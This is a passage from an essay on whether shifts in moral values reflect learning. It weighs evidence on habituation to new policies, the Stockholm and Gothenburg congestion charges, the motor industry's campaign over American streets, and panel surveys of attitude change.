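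In the first study, Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles in 2014, and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later respondents thought the ban less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights. But the two groups were made up of different people, recruited through Facebook, and groups this small can easily differ by chance.

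In 2015 Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant and bar patios. Laurin asked Ontario smokers how much of their smoking they did in these places, then asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 others two days after it. The first group repeated their earlier estimates, but the second group said they had smoked there less than they had first reported. The ban could not have changed how much they had smoked there in the past. Laurin thinks the smokers made the ban less upsetting by deciding that it hardly affected them. They may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher how often they had done something that was now illegal.

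The third study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration, surveying them in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after the ceremony. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative, though this ratio does not measure how far anyone's views moved. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the pattern also held among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration.

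A shift within days cannot be a response to results, because there were hardly any yet. Three days into a presidency, nobody's wages or safety have had time to change, and a week without bottled water does not noticeably reduce a city's waste. People could have learned small things, such as that carrying a flask is little trouble. But Trump's ratings also rose among people who said they had learned nothing recently that changed their opinion. If Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead, it seems likely that some of Trump's supporters would have warmed to her, since his opponents warmed to him.

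This is reasonable evidence that some kind of habituation exists, but poor evidence about how much it explains over decades. The effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* mentions that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognised them in *Roe v. Wade*, while the Court's decision on same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift.

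People can also get used to a rule without adopting the values behind it. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* covers daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their opinions of smoking did not generally become more negative, and they became less likely to agree that society disapproved of it, although the researchers had expected them to see smoking as less normal over time. *De-normalizing sugar-sweetened beverage consumption* reports that after taxes on sugary drinks took effect in San Francisco and Oakland, San Francisco residents came to see fruit drinks as less healthy, but attitudes to the other drinks did not clearly change in either city.

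### Repetition and the sense of what is normal

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reported seven experiments in which people judged a misdeed less severely if they had already read an identical description of it. The experiments included 3,301 people of 55 nationalities, who made 73,265 judgments. The effect is small. In an experiment of this type with 1,003 people, participants gave familiar misdeeds an average unethicality rating of 68.65 and new ones 70.52, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

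The effect also appears outside a single sitting. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to 607 American adults as they went about their lives. After 15 days the participants rated these deeds as less unethical than ones they had not seen before. Repetition also made the headlines seem more true, so doubt about the stories does not explain the change. A likelier explanation, given by Vanderbilt University (2023), is that repeated headlines made people less angry, and the less angry they felt, the less unethical they judged the deed.

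A headline seen for the fifth time contains no new information about the company or the animals, so the change in people's judgment is not learning. Repetition would presumably have the same effect for any wrong in the news. But the wrongs came to seem only slightly less unethical, which is far from acceptable, and two weeks of text messages are too short a test to show whether the effect keeps growing over years.

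Habituation may also work through the idea of normality. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, found in four studies that people's sense of what is normal depends both on what they think is common and on what they think is good. For example, if people believe that the typical office worker takes 10 minutes for lunch and that 30 would be ideal, they might call 15 minutes normal.

If lunches shrink to five minutes, people's idea of a normal lunch should shrink too. Because "normal" carries some approval, a worker who takes twenty minutes may begin to look idle, although nobody has argued that short lunches are better. The finding is only that values affect what seems normal. The reverse influence, which the worker's case assumes, is plausible but needs its own evidence. Values also slow habituation, because a practice that people think is bad will not seem entirely normal even when it is common.

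### The Stockholm congestion charge

The evidence from Stockholm covers a longer period. Researchers there tracked public opinion on a congestion charge for years and also measured its effects. A congestion charge is a fee for driving in a crowded part of a city at busy times. Stockholm's mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce one. The small Green party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting the national government, and got it.

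Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that traffic across the ring fell by about 22% and congestion by 30 to 50%. In September, after the trial had ended, 53% of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. It returned permanently in 2007.

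People in Stockholm argued in moral terms even about a road charge. Opponents said that the poor could not afford to travel, and that the charge broke a promise and so had no democratic legitimacy. Some supporters gave the impression that driving was wrong in itself.

Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, started a similar charge in January 2013, mainly to help pay for a package of transport projects, the largest of them a rail tunnel. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) explain in *The Gothenburg congestion charge* that the city had little congestion to begin with and that more of its people depended on cars. Public transport carried 26% of commuting trips on the affected routes, compared with 77% in Stockholm. Much of the long-run record on both cities comes from Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*.

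| | Stockholm | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the charge | 43% (2004), 34% (2005) | Just over 30% (2011), 27% (just before the start) |
| Support after it began | 53% (April 2006), 65% (December 2007) | 51% (autumn 2014) |
| Referendum | 53% in favour (September 2006) | 57% against (September 2014) |
| Later support | 68% (2011), over 70% (2013), 60% (2016, after a price rise) | Falling after a price rise in 2015 |

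The surveys asked different questions in the two cities, so small differences mean little. Börjesson also reports that 55% voted against the charge in Gothenburg. The city's council kept the charge despite the vote, which was only advisory.

About two years after the charge began, support had risen by 31 points in Stockholm and 24 in Gothenburg. Yet according to Börjesson, the charge left most Gothenburg residents worse off. If support had depended on the benefits, the two increases should have differed much more.

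### Better results, or just used to it?

The usual explanation for the rise in support for Stockholm's congestion charge was that people saw the traffic improve and changed their minds. Eliasson checked this with six surveys from 2004 to 2011. At any one time, people who thought the charge reduced congestion were much more likely to support it. But for this to explain the rise in support, many people would have had to start believing that the charge reduced congestion.

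Suppose half a city expects large benefits from the charge and 75% of that half support it, while the other half expects no benefits and only 15% of them support it. Overall support is then 45%. If a tenth of the city's population moved from the second group to the first and supported the charge at the same rate as that group, overall support would rise by six points. Even if everyone in the second group moved, it would rise by only 30 points, less than the 34-point rise in Stockholm between 2005 and 2011.

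Eliasson did this calculation in more detail. He divided people into twelve groups by their beliefs about the charge and how much it affected them, held support within each group at its 2004 level, and let only the sizes of the groups change. The changes in group size explained a minor part of the shift. Belief in the benefits had risen somewhat in 2006, but by 2010 and 2011 it had returned to about its original level, while support stayed high.

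Support had risen within the groups instead. Among people who thought the charge had brought "some benefits", it rose from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%. It more than tripled among those who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%, so self-interest does not explain the change either. Eliasson notes one weakness, which is that "some benefits" may have meant something different to people in 2011 than in 2005. A similar change in the meaning of "no effect" seems less likely.

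People also misremembered their own opinions. Between 2005 and 2006 the share intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points, but in 2007 only 13% of respondents said they had become more positive during 2006. Someone who has forgotten objecting is unlikely to have weighed the objection against the results and rejected it.

Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city's congestion charge began to find out why attitudes to it changed. Besides status quo bias, they considered whether benefits and costs had differed from what people expected, how the city used the money, whether people had come to see the charge as a different kind of measure, and whether related attitudes, such as those to taxes and the environment, had changed. They concluded that status quo bias was the main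 cause and that some of the other factors contributed, but that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

One mechanism Eliasson mentions is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Suppose a driver would pay a €2 charge to save time worth €1.50, and losses count double. Before the charge is introduced, the €2 feels like a loss of €4 against a gain of €1.50, so the driver opposes it. A year later, abolition would give back €2 but take away the saved time, which now feels like a loss of €3, so the driver opposes abolition. The driver prefers whichever arrangement is already in place, even though the traffic and the price are the same in both cases.

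This explanation does not fully fit the Stockholm vote, which took place more than a month after the charge had stopped. If approval can change within days of a law taking effect, as in Laurin's studies, one might expect it to change back as quickly when the law lapses. Voters still chose the charge, perhaps because they saw its absence as temporary. Eliasson's surveys cannot show whether support dipped during the year without the charge, because none took place in that year.

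Gothenburg is harder to explain by habituation alone. Support there fell after the price rise and kept falling, even though people had had longer to get used to the charge. Börjesson suggests several possible reasons, including the small effect on travel times and the spending of the money on projects that benefit few people. If she is right, some of Gothenburg's residents were judging the results.

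Eliasson thought that attitudes had changed in Stockholm mainly because people came to see the charge as a different kind of issue. During the quarrel they connected it with taxes, personal freedom or the environment, about which they already had strong feelings. Later all the parties accepted it, the money went towards a new road, and it became a technical matter. The improvement in traffic plays only a modest part in this explanation too.

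A trial can be deliberate even if much of the public comes to support the policy for reasons other than its results. Stockholm's trial did fairly well on the five tests, with a time limit, published measurements and a vote that could have ended the policy. But if living with a charge raises support whatever its effects, a vote held afterwards favours keeping it. With 53% in favour, a rise of a little over three points from habituation would have been enough to decide the result.

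### When familiarity is evidence

The obvious reply is that people learn from familiarity. They had feared crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, and when these did not appear they had a good reason to object less. In *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009) came to a similar view. They agreed that a better understanding of the concrete effects was not the main cause, but thought people had learned from personal experience what the charge meant for their own well-being.

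After the trial, people in Stockholm had lived both with and without the charge. Eliasson found that drivers did not notice giving up about three-quarters of the car trips that disappeared. Those trips cannot have mattered much to them, so the charge was probably less of a burden than they had feared. But he doubted that this could explain such a large rise in support, which continued for years and included people the charge had never affected.

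How much an uneventful year should reassure anyone depends on whether trouble would have shown by then. Suppose a commuter thinks there is an even chance that the charge will cause serious overcrowding on the trains, and a 90% chance of noticing it within a year if it does. If the year passes quietly, the chance that the fear was right falls to

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

It would be unreasonable to keep objecting as strongly as before. But suppose any harm would be slow, with only a 5% chance of showing in the first year. A year without visible harm then lowers the chance that the practice is harmful only from 50% to 49%. People who have stopped worrying by then have become used to the risk without learning much about it, like a cook who skips the slow steps in preparing manioc and feels well all week.

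Turnover among the people affected also makes slow harms harder to notice. Eliasson points out that in any year 20 to 25% of the workforce change or start jobs and 15 to 20% of the population move house, so fewer and fewer people have a relevant "before" to compare with. By the time the damage is large enough to see, people may think things have always been that way.

Reassurance is also worth little when the people harmed can't make their complaints heard by those who judge. If overcrowding would be bad enough to notice 90% of the time, but the commuter hears from the affected passengers only one time in ten, a quiet year lowers the chance of overcrowding only to 48%. In Stockholm, surrounding municipalities had no legal say. Some held their own votes, mostly where opposition was already strong, and a majority of all votes cast opposed the charge. But people living inside the ring paid more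 on average and gained less time, so it would be unfair to conclude that city voters had pushed the cost onto their neighbours.

The problem is clearer in Gothenburg. Many low-income commuters there depend on their cars, and low-income households with cars spend a larger share of their income on the charge. They could at least vote in 2014, although the council then ignored the result. Decades of future revenue from the charge are already committed to repaying loans for the transport projects, so some of the people who will pay had not been born when the city voted. The projects include a tunnel with estimated benefits of 45 cents for every euro spent.

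## The interests of the powerful

Gothenburg's council could keep its charge after losing the vote because it had the power to decide. Skeptics make the larger claim that power also shapes what people think is right. Marx and Engels gave the classic statement of this view in *The German Ideology*, written in 1845 and 1846: "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." They reasoned that the class that owns the means of material production also controls the means of producing ideas, so people with no presses or schools of their own mostly end up with the ideas of those who have them.

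Taken strictly, the view that values follow the interests of the powerful leaves almost no role for learning. It is also hard to test, because a supporter can explain away any exception. If a reform hurts the rulers, a supporter could say that a new class was already taking over, or that the old one was making concessions to prevent a revolt.

A weaker claim is that power determines which new options are tried and who is harmed by mistakes. People may still learn, but only from the options that others have left open to them, and the harm may fall on people who were not consulted. This version is easier to check, because one can look for options that were never tried and find out who was harmed.

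### How cars won the American street

In 1910 most Americans thought a city street was for everyone, including pedestrians, pushcart vendors and children at play. By 1930 most agreed, some grudgingly, that it was chiefly for motor vehicles. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton argues that people had to change their idea of what a street was for before engineers could rebuild it for cars. His article *Street Rivals* (2007), from the same research, follows the change in detail.

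At first the law favoured people on foot. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, not to motorists. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries almost always made the driver pay, whoever had caused the accident. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, which took away most of the advantage of owning a car. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a Brooklyn man who thought that a pedestrian would naturally resent the intrusion "as an American citizen".

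Police could hardly enforce such low limits, and deaths rose. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. Safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children.

Many people wanted cars to have governors, devices that would stop them from going above a set speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring governors set at 25 miles per hour. The city's motor businesses paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by seven to one. In Smithsonian magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*, Norton says the petition gave the industry "an absolute panic attack". The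 industry had usually joined other people's safety campaigns, but after the petition it started to run its own.

In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the big manufacturers, set up a news service. Newspapers filled in its forms about local accidents, and the Chamber decided who had been at fault and sent the papers its statistics. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the service, was telling colleagues that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents.

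A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was originally someone who did not know how to walk in a city and got in other people's way. Motorists began using the insult for anyone who crossed the street where they wanted to drive. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used the word up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

Jaywalking had become an offence earlier. According to KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of ‘jaywalking’* (2026), Kansas City banned crossing outside the crosswalks in 1911, with fines of $5 to $50, and made its first arrest in January 1912. Some women hit policemen with their parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

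Los Angeles was more successful. Motor interests dominated its traffic commission, whose president was Studebaker's top regional salesman. The commission hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft new rules. The city council passed them over the mayor's veto, and they took effect in January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it publicised the rules, and for a week every local radio station broadcast talks about them every night. The police then mostly whistled at offenders instead of fining them, and the offenders had to walk back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Within a year a reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals. By 1927 a version of these rules was the model for the whole country.

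Children got similar treatment. In Detroit, 1,300 schoolchildren watched the 1925 trial of a twelve-year-old for jaywalking. A jury of pupils sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week.

### Safety, and who had to give way

Part of this was learning from experience that once cars went faster than about 20 miles per hour, a small misjudgement by a driver or pedestrian could be fatal. Parents did not need the motor industry to tell them to make their children look both ways. The Los Angeles automobile club also proposed that the city borrow money for pedestrian tunnels near schools. Voters agreed, and the club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children, though the club was also pleased that they sped up traffic.

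But the deaths showed only that fast cars and people on foot are dangerous together, and a city could respond by slowing the cars or by removing the people. Braking distance rises roughly with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 35 mph needs about twice as far to brake as one travelling at 25 mph. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs wanted their cities to require speed governors and 161 did not, although the speeds they suggested averaged about 35 mph. Cincinnati never tried its governors, so it never found out how many lives they would have saved or how much harm the slower journeys would have done.

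The new rules also changed who bore the financial cost of mistakes. Norton told KCUR that automobile clubs in Kansas City were anxious because courts held drivers liable for hitting people who had a legal right to be in the road. Once crossing there was illegal, a driver could blame the victim.

The timing also suggests that the industry's interests played a part. As deaths rose through the early 1920s, the public was angry mainly at cars. Newspapers began to shift the blame to pedestrians in 1924, just after the Cincinnati vote, when the industry had reorganised its publicity. No discovery about accidents that year seems to explain the shift. The news service fails the fourth of the five tests, because Graham had reached his verdict before he had any results.

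Other historians think the industry's campaign mattered less. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public chose cars because it preferred them to mass transport. Clay McShane put more weight on city planners and other elites who wanted to rebuild cities around the car. Norton thinks most historians have focused so much on vehicles that they have obscured the earlier clash between motorists and pedestrians, though he credits McShane with documenting some of it in New York. Bottles still has a point, because the number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to about 23 million in 1929. Many people who had feared cars at the start of the decade were therefore driving one by the end, and that alone would have changed a lot of minds. Norton grants that the favourable coverage in Los Angeles may have reflected what readers already thought,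 and that nobody can prove advertising bought it.

The Cincinnati vote is ambiguous in the same way. If all 42,000 signers had voted for governors, a defeat by seven to one would have required 294,000 votes against, in a city of fewer than 420,000 people, including children. Many of the signers must therefore have stayed home or voted no. The campaign may have frightened them, or they may have heard an objection they thought was sound.

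Focusing on the 1920s also makes the change look more sudden than it was. Electric streetcars were already endangering pedestrians in the late nineteenth century, and Kansas City passed its law twelve years before the industry's panic. Rising car ownership would likely have pushed most pedestrians aside eventually. The campaign probably sped this up, and it did much to persuade people that pedestrians were in the wrong.

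### Acceptance that power produced

By 1930 most Americans accepted the new arrangement, but their acceptance may not show that it suited them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. He called this the critical theory principle. A king who drills his subjects into believing in his right to rule cannot cite their belief as evidence of that right.

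Williams also expressed the idea by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Many beliefs that people acquire under pressure survive this test. Children learn geography because the law makes them go to school, but their teachers have no obvious reason to teach it unless it is true, and the children can check some of it themselves.

By the late 1920s the American Automobile Association was the leading provider of classroom safety lessons. Suppose a pupil came home from one believing that a car could kill her and that the street belonged to cars. She could confirm the danger at any busy corner, but she had only been told that the street belonged to cars, by people repeating what a motorists' club wanted her to hear. The club would have wanted her to believe it whether or not it was fair. Knowing this would give her no reason to doubt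 the danger, but she would need some other reason to think that she was the one who should keep out of the way.

On the street, power produced acceptance more directly. The Los Angeles rules gave pedestrians the right to stop traffic by raising a hand at crossings without signals. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, nobody used this right because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. Norton thinks motorists' most persuasive claim to the road was the physical threat they posed. People stayed out of the road because cars might hit them, and an empty road then looked like a place meant for cars.

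The Cincinnati voters are harder to classify. Nobody forced them to vote no, but they had heard much more from one side than the other. Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Hardly any democratic decision will pass the test if every well-funded argument counts, but if only threats count, the classroom lessons will pass too.

Aytac (2022) makes a different objection in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. Williams wanted to derive the standards for judging politics from political life itself, and Aytac argues that Williams's principle about how people come by their beliefs does not fit that plan. This is a problem for Williams's theory of legitimate government, but it matters less here, where the question is only whether people's acceptance is good evidence.

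A belief that fails the test may still be true. A soap company has an obvious motive for teaching children to wash their hands, but children should still wash them. Streets mainly for cars might have been the better arrangement if faster journeys for millions of people were worth more than what pedestrians and children lost. The industry's motives don't affect that comparison, just as abolition would be no worse even if it had suited some industrialists. Interested parties can also learn things, and pay for other people to learn them. The motives do matter when someone relies on the industry's figures, or argues that the change must have been an improvement because people came to accept it.

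### Discontent as feedback

The main reply to the ruling-ideas thesis is that rulers cannot ignore other people's interests for ever without trouble. Peter Railton, an American philosopher, worked this out in 1986. His standard was what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Societies that fall short of this standard, he argued, tend to generate pressure to move towards it. The mechanism has roughly five steps:

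1. An arrangement neglects the interests of some group.
2. Members of the group grow frustrated. They may become alienated or stop respecting authority while they and everyone else still believe that the society is just.
3. Circumstances let the frustration out. The group gains money or new ways to organise, repression weakens, or people stop thinking that change is impossible.
4. The group and its allies press others to take its interests into account.
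5. Those in charge give way, at least in part, and the norms that people learn begin to cover the group. If the new norms still neglect it, the source of discontent remains.

Railton's examples include revolts against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. People can take part in such movements without running a trial or having a correct theory of justice. Those who protest often want only to get their old customary rights back, as pedestrians did in the 1920s. So the process need not be deliberate, but it could still be reliable in some conditions. Railton thought it let people treat history as something like experimental evidence about which practices serve everyone's interests.

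Kansas City provides a small example of the fourth step. In January 1967, after several accidents at a junction without a traffic signal, 175 people stopped rush-hour traffic by forming a line across the road. KCUR's *Free to jaywalk* (2026) includes a photograph of the march. A spokesman said the marches would continue until the city put in lights. Feedback on jaywalking itself took far longer. The city kept a version of its 1911 law for more than a century, until the protests that followed George Floyd's death led its leaders to look at the law's consequences. Those protests were mainly about how the police treated Black people, and involved the right to cross a road only indirectly.

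Railton did not claim that history always moves this way. He expected norms to come closest to his standard where nearly everyone can hurt nearly everyone else, which would explain why prohibitions on theft and aggression are so well established. He expected much slower progress where one side has little to fear from the other, as with slavery or caste. Plantation slavery in the Americas appeared late in history and lasted hundreds of years.

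But pressure depends on how well people can organise as well as on how much they suffer. Suppose a traffic rule gives each of 10,000 drivers 5 units of benefit and does each of 100,000 pedestrians 1 unit of harm. If everyone counts equally, the rule does twice as much harm as good. Now suppose one driver in five campaigns for it and one pedestrian in fifty campaigns against it, each in proportion to their own stake. The drivers' pressure comes to 10,000 and the pedestrians' to 2,000, so the harmful rule wins. It would lose only if more than one pedestrian in ten campaigned.

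Motorists had grievances of their own around 1920. Juries sided against them, and speed limits made their cars nearly pointless. They organised, found allies and got the norms changed, much as in Railton's mechanism. A campaign for the vote would look similar, and one can tell the two apart only by working out what everyone else gained or lost. Railton himself said that his theory does not endorse norms merely because this process produced them.

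Some groups cannot exert pressure at all. Railton mentions children and future generations, who depend on other people to adopt their interests. Bereaved parents did this for children killed by cars, and had some success for a few years. People who will be born in two hundred years don't yet have parents who could campaign for them. Animals are in an even worse position. They can resist individually but cannot join a movement, and Railton described his own standard as impartial but human. By that standard, animals seem to count only as far as some people care about them.

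Even people who could protest may not, because they live too far apart to organise or fear the consequences. Railton also allowed that upbringing can keep people from wanting what would be good for them, in which case they feel no frustration and the process stops at the second step. Williams's worry is most damaging to Railton's reply here, because a power that teaches people to accept it also removes the discontent that would have corrected it. Children who lost the use of the street in the 1920s knew what they had lost, but a child born in 1930 was taught from the start that the street was for cars. She might have been just as much worse off for having nowhere to play, yet she saw nothing to complain about.

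## Whether people changed their minds for reasons

Chance, habit and power can all change values without anyone finding a good reason for the change. But many philosophers and psychologists think much of the change happened because large numbers of people thought a question through and reached better beliefs. People can reason about an arrangement that nobody has tried, so this need not involve trial and error. It would still be a way of correcting mistakes, though, so it would count against the skeptical view.

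### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give an unusually detailed version of this claim in *A Better Ape* (2022). They call its main mechanism consistency reasoning. A person notices that she judges two cases differently even though she sees no morally relevant difference between them. She can live with the inconsistency or revise whichever judgment is harder to defend. Most people dislike being inconsistent, so they often revise.

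Suppose a landlady would never turn away a couple for being Catholic but does turn away two men who live together. When her nephew asks what the difference is, she says that male couples soon split up and leave the landlord with an empty flat. Then she finds out that the two men across the road have rented the same flat for nineteen years, so she can no longer rely on that difference.

Consistency alone does not tell her which judgment to change, because she could also treat the cases alike by refusing Catholics. Kumar and Campbell answer that as people learn what members of other groups are really like, and how much harm those groups suffer, they tend to revise their judgments towards inclusion and equality. Kumar and Campbell apply this to slavery, racism, homophobia, the position of women and the treatment of animals. They also expect such progress to last longer than progress through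 drift or prestige, because people who appreciate the reasons for a view have grounds for keeping it.

If this is right, reasoning and experience work together. The landlady needed both an argument and someone who had lived across the road for nineteen years.

### Half a point on a seven-point scale

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found very little evidence that reasoning is a direct cause of moral progress, meaning that enough individuals reason their way to new beliefs for the changes to add up across a society. Reasoning would be an indirect cause if a few people reasoned and the rest copied them, obeyed a new law or followed the fashion.

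Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one of the experiments, people judged two cases in which saving five people means that one person dies. Someone kills that person by pushing him in one case, while in the other he dies as a side effect and nobody touches him. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to give both cases the same rating. Kumar and Campbell think these readers saw no relevant difference between the cases and so matched their second judgment to their first.

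Other psychologists have explained the effect without consistency reasoning, and it is also small. Reading the pushing case first moved the average rating of the other case by half a point on a seven-point scale. Someone who goes from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust has moved much further. It is also doubtful whether dilemmas of this kind reveal much about how people come to accept equality. Almost 80% of the published studies on reasoning and moral judgment in a review by Rehren used them. Most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found no significant effect on people's judgments.

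Small effects could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted. Eight shifts of half a point would take someone from 2 to 6 on the scale. But if half of the accumulated change fades before each new shift, the total never exceeds one point, however many shifts there are. If only a tenth fades, the total can approach five points. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has measured how long the changes last, and they found no good evidence on how often people reason about moral questions in daily life.

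### What the historical cases leave out

Kumar and Campbell also argue from several historical cases in which attitudes to a group improved after better information about it became available. Rehren and Blunden say that to show the information caused the improvement, a historian must establish that the two were correlated, that the information came first, and that nothing else caused both.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks because individuals do the reasoning. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which, over ten years, 300 learn that gay couples live much as other couples do, and 300 become more accepting. These may not be the same people. If only 90 people did both, that is the overlap one would expect by chance, and learning the facts made no difference. No historical case has records that would show whether the people who learned the facts were the ones who became more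 accepting. Kumar and Campbell mostly show only that information became easier to get, which is weaker evidence than showing that people learned it. The internet made scientific information far easier to find, but the public's average knowledge of science has barely moved in thirty years.

The order of events is also uncertain. People who mix with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but less prejudiced people may be more willing to mix in the first place. Education, rising income or an open personality might also make someone both better informed and more tolerant.

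Even if new facts did change people's minds, they may not have done so through reasoning. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge about the other group. This counts against a theory of moral reasoning more than against the idea of moral learning. A man who dreads having gay neighbours but finds he likes them once they move in has learned from experience, even if he never compares two cases or notices an inconsistency.

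Rehren and Blunden conclude that we do not know whether reasoning causes moral progress, not that it has no effect. Their criticism of the evidence seems right. But most claims that wealth, habituation or powerful interests changed people's values would fail the same three conditions, so the criticism does little to support the skeptical view. It also does not address indirect effects. A few abolitionists, for example, could have come to oppose slavery through reasoning and then won others over by quite different means. This would fit Mill's picture of a few innovators and a public that follows.

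### Old arguments and new behaviour

Robin Hanson has a different reason to doubt that arguments did much to change people's minds. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, he compares morality with statistics and with arranging a home. When a researcher uses a statistical test, we can identify the test, trace it to its inventor, and see what it newly allows people to do. People can also explain why they keep the pans next to the cooker, and most become more satisfied with their homes as they get older. But the reasons they give have hardly improved over the generations. Modern homes are better mostly because they are bigger and contain nicer things.

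Hanson thinks morality is like the way people arrange their homes. He says each generation cites new books and speakers, but the arguments are much like ones people knew long before, and the new details make little difference to what ordinary people do. This suggests to him that people use moral arguments to justify what they would have done anyway. They may have changed because they became richer and safer, which makes it easier to act morally, or because their standards drifted.

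This is good evidence against the idea that moral thinkers make discoveries that then spread through teachers, as statistical methods do. It is weaker evidence against learning in general, because a new fact can make an old argument more convincing. The landlady, for example, had probably heard all her life that one should treat like cases alike. Householders also learn by trial and error where to put the pans, but they mostly fail the last of the five tests, which requires a verdict that people keep and pass on, so that each generation starts from a better position than the one before.

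### Do adults change their minds?

Panel surveys question the same people several times, so they provide some of the individual records that are missing from history. They can show whether adults changed their minds and kept their new views, but not whether anyone reasoned.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how people answer the same question over the years. In the settled-dispositions model, people form a baseline view early in life and keep returning to it, though their answers vary because of the news, their mood or a misread question. In the active-updating model, a change becomes the new baseline for later answers.

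Three rounds of questions are enough to tell the models apart. Suppose that on a five-point scale a woman answers 2 in 2006 and 4 in 2008. If her view is settled, both answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess for 2010 is 3. If she has updated, the best guess is 4, and her answer from 2006 no longer matters. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

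Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant that is the same for everyone, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight φ is the second answer's share of that prediction. It is 0.5 if views are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

They estimated φ for 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, using panels from 2006 to 2014. On 75 of the questions they found no sign of updating, and on most of them φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two rounds. If these changes were only temporary, about half, or 129 people, would still have given the new answer in the third round. In fact 147 did, so about 18 people seem to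 have changed their minds for good. That is less than 1% of the sample, and φ was higher on this question than on three-quarters of the others.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the work with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. Treating each question in each panel separately gave them 536 data sets. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these and the active-updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The active-updating model fitted better in all three panels on only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar rather than about moral opinions. On questions about gender, the settled-dispositions model fitted better in 89% of the data sets.

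This seems to count against the idea that adults reason or learn their way to new values. One gap in the evidence is that the equation cannot detect a change that everybody makes together. If every respondent became one point more tolerant between the second and third rounds, the shift would change α but not φ. The later method partly closes this gap. A model with no updating and no change in the average fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably, so there were probably few shared shifts to miss.

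Each panel also lasted only four years, and slow change can add up. If 1% of people make a lasting change every two years, about 18% will have made at least one over forty years of adult life. If most of them move in the same direction, public opinion will change considerably, but the shift would be hard to see in a four-year panel.

Longer surveys do find lasting change. The sociologist Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like from six long-running panels in five countries. It found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives, but only a little compared with the stable differences between people. Kiley's later *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 questions from seven surveys, also finds that change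 within individuals is common but generally small. The earlier dispute was about whether people change, but asking how much they change would have been more useful.

In both cases "small" means small compared with the differences between people, and such changes can still matter to a society. Suppose views on an issue are scored from 0 to 100 and most people are about 25 points from the average. If everyone's score rises by five points each decade, the differences between people stay the same, but the average rises by 20 points in forty years.

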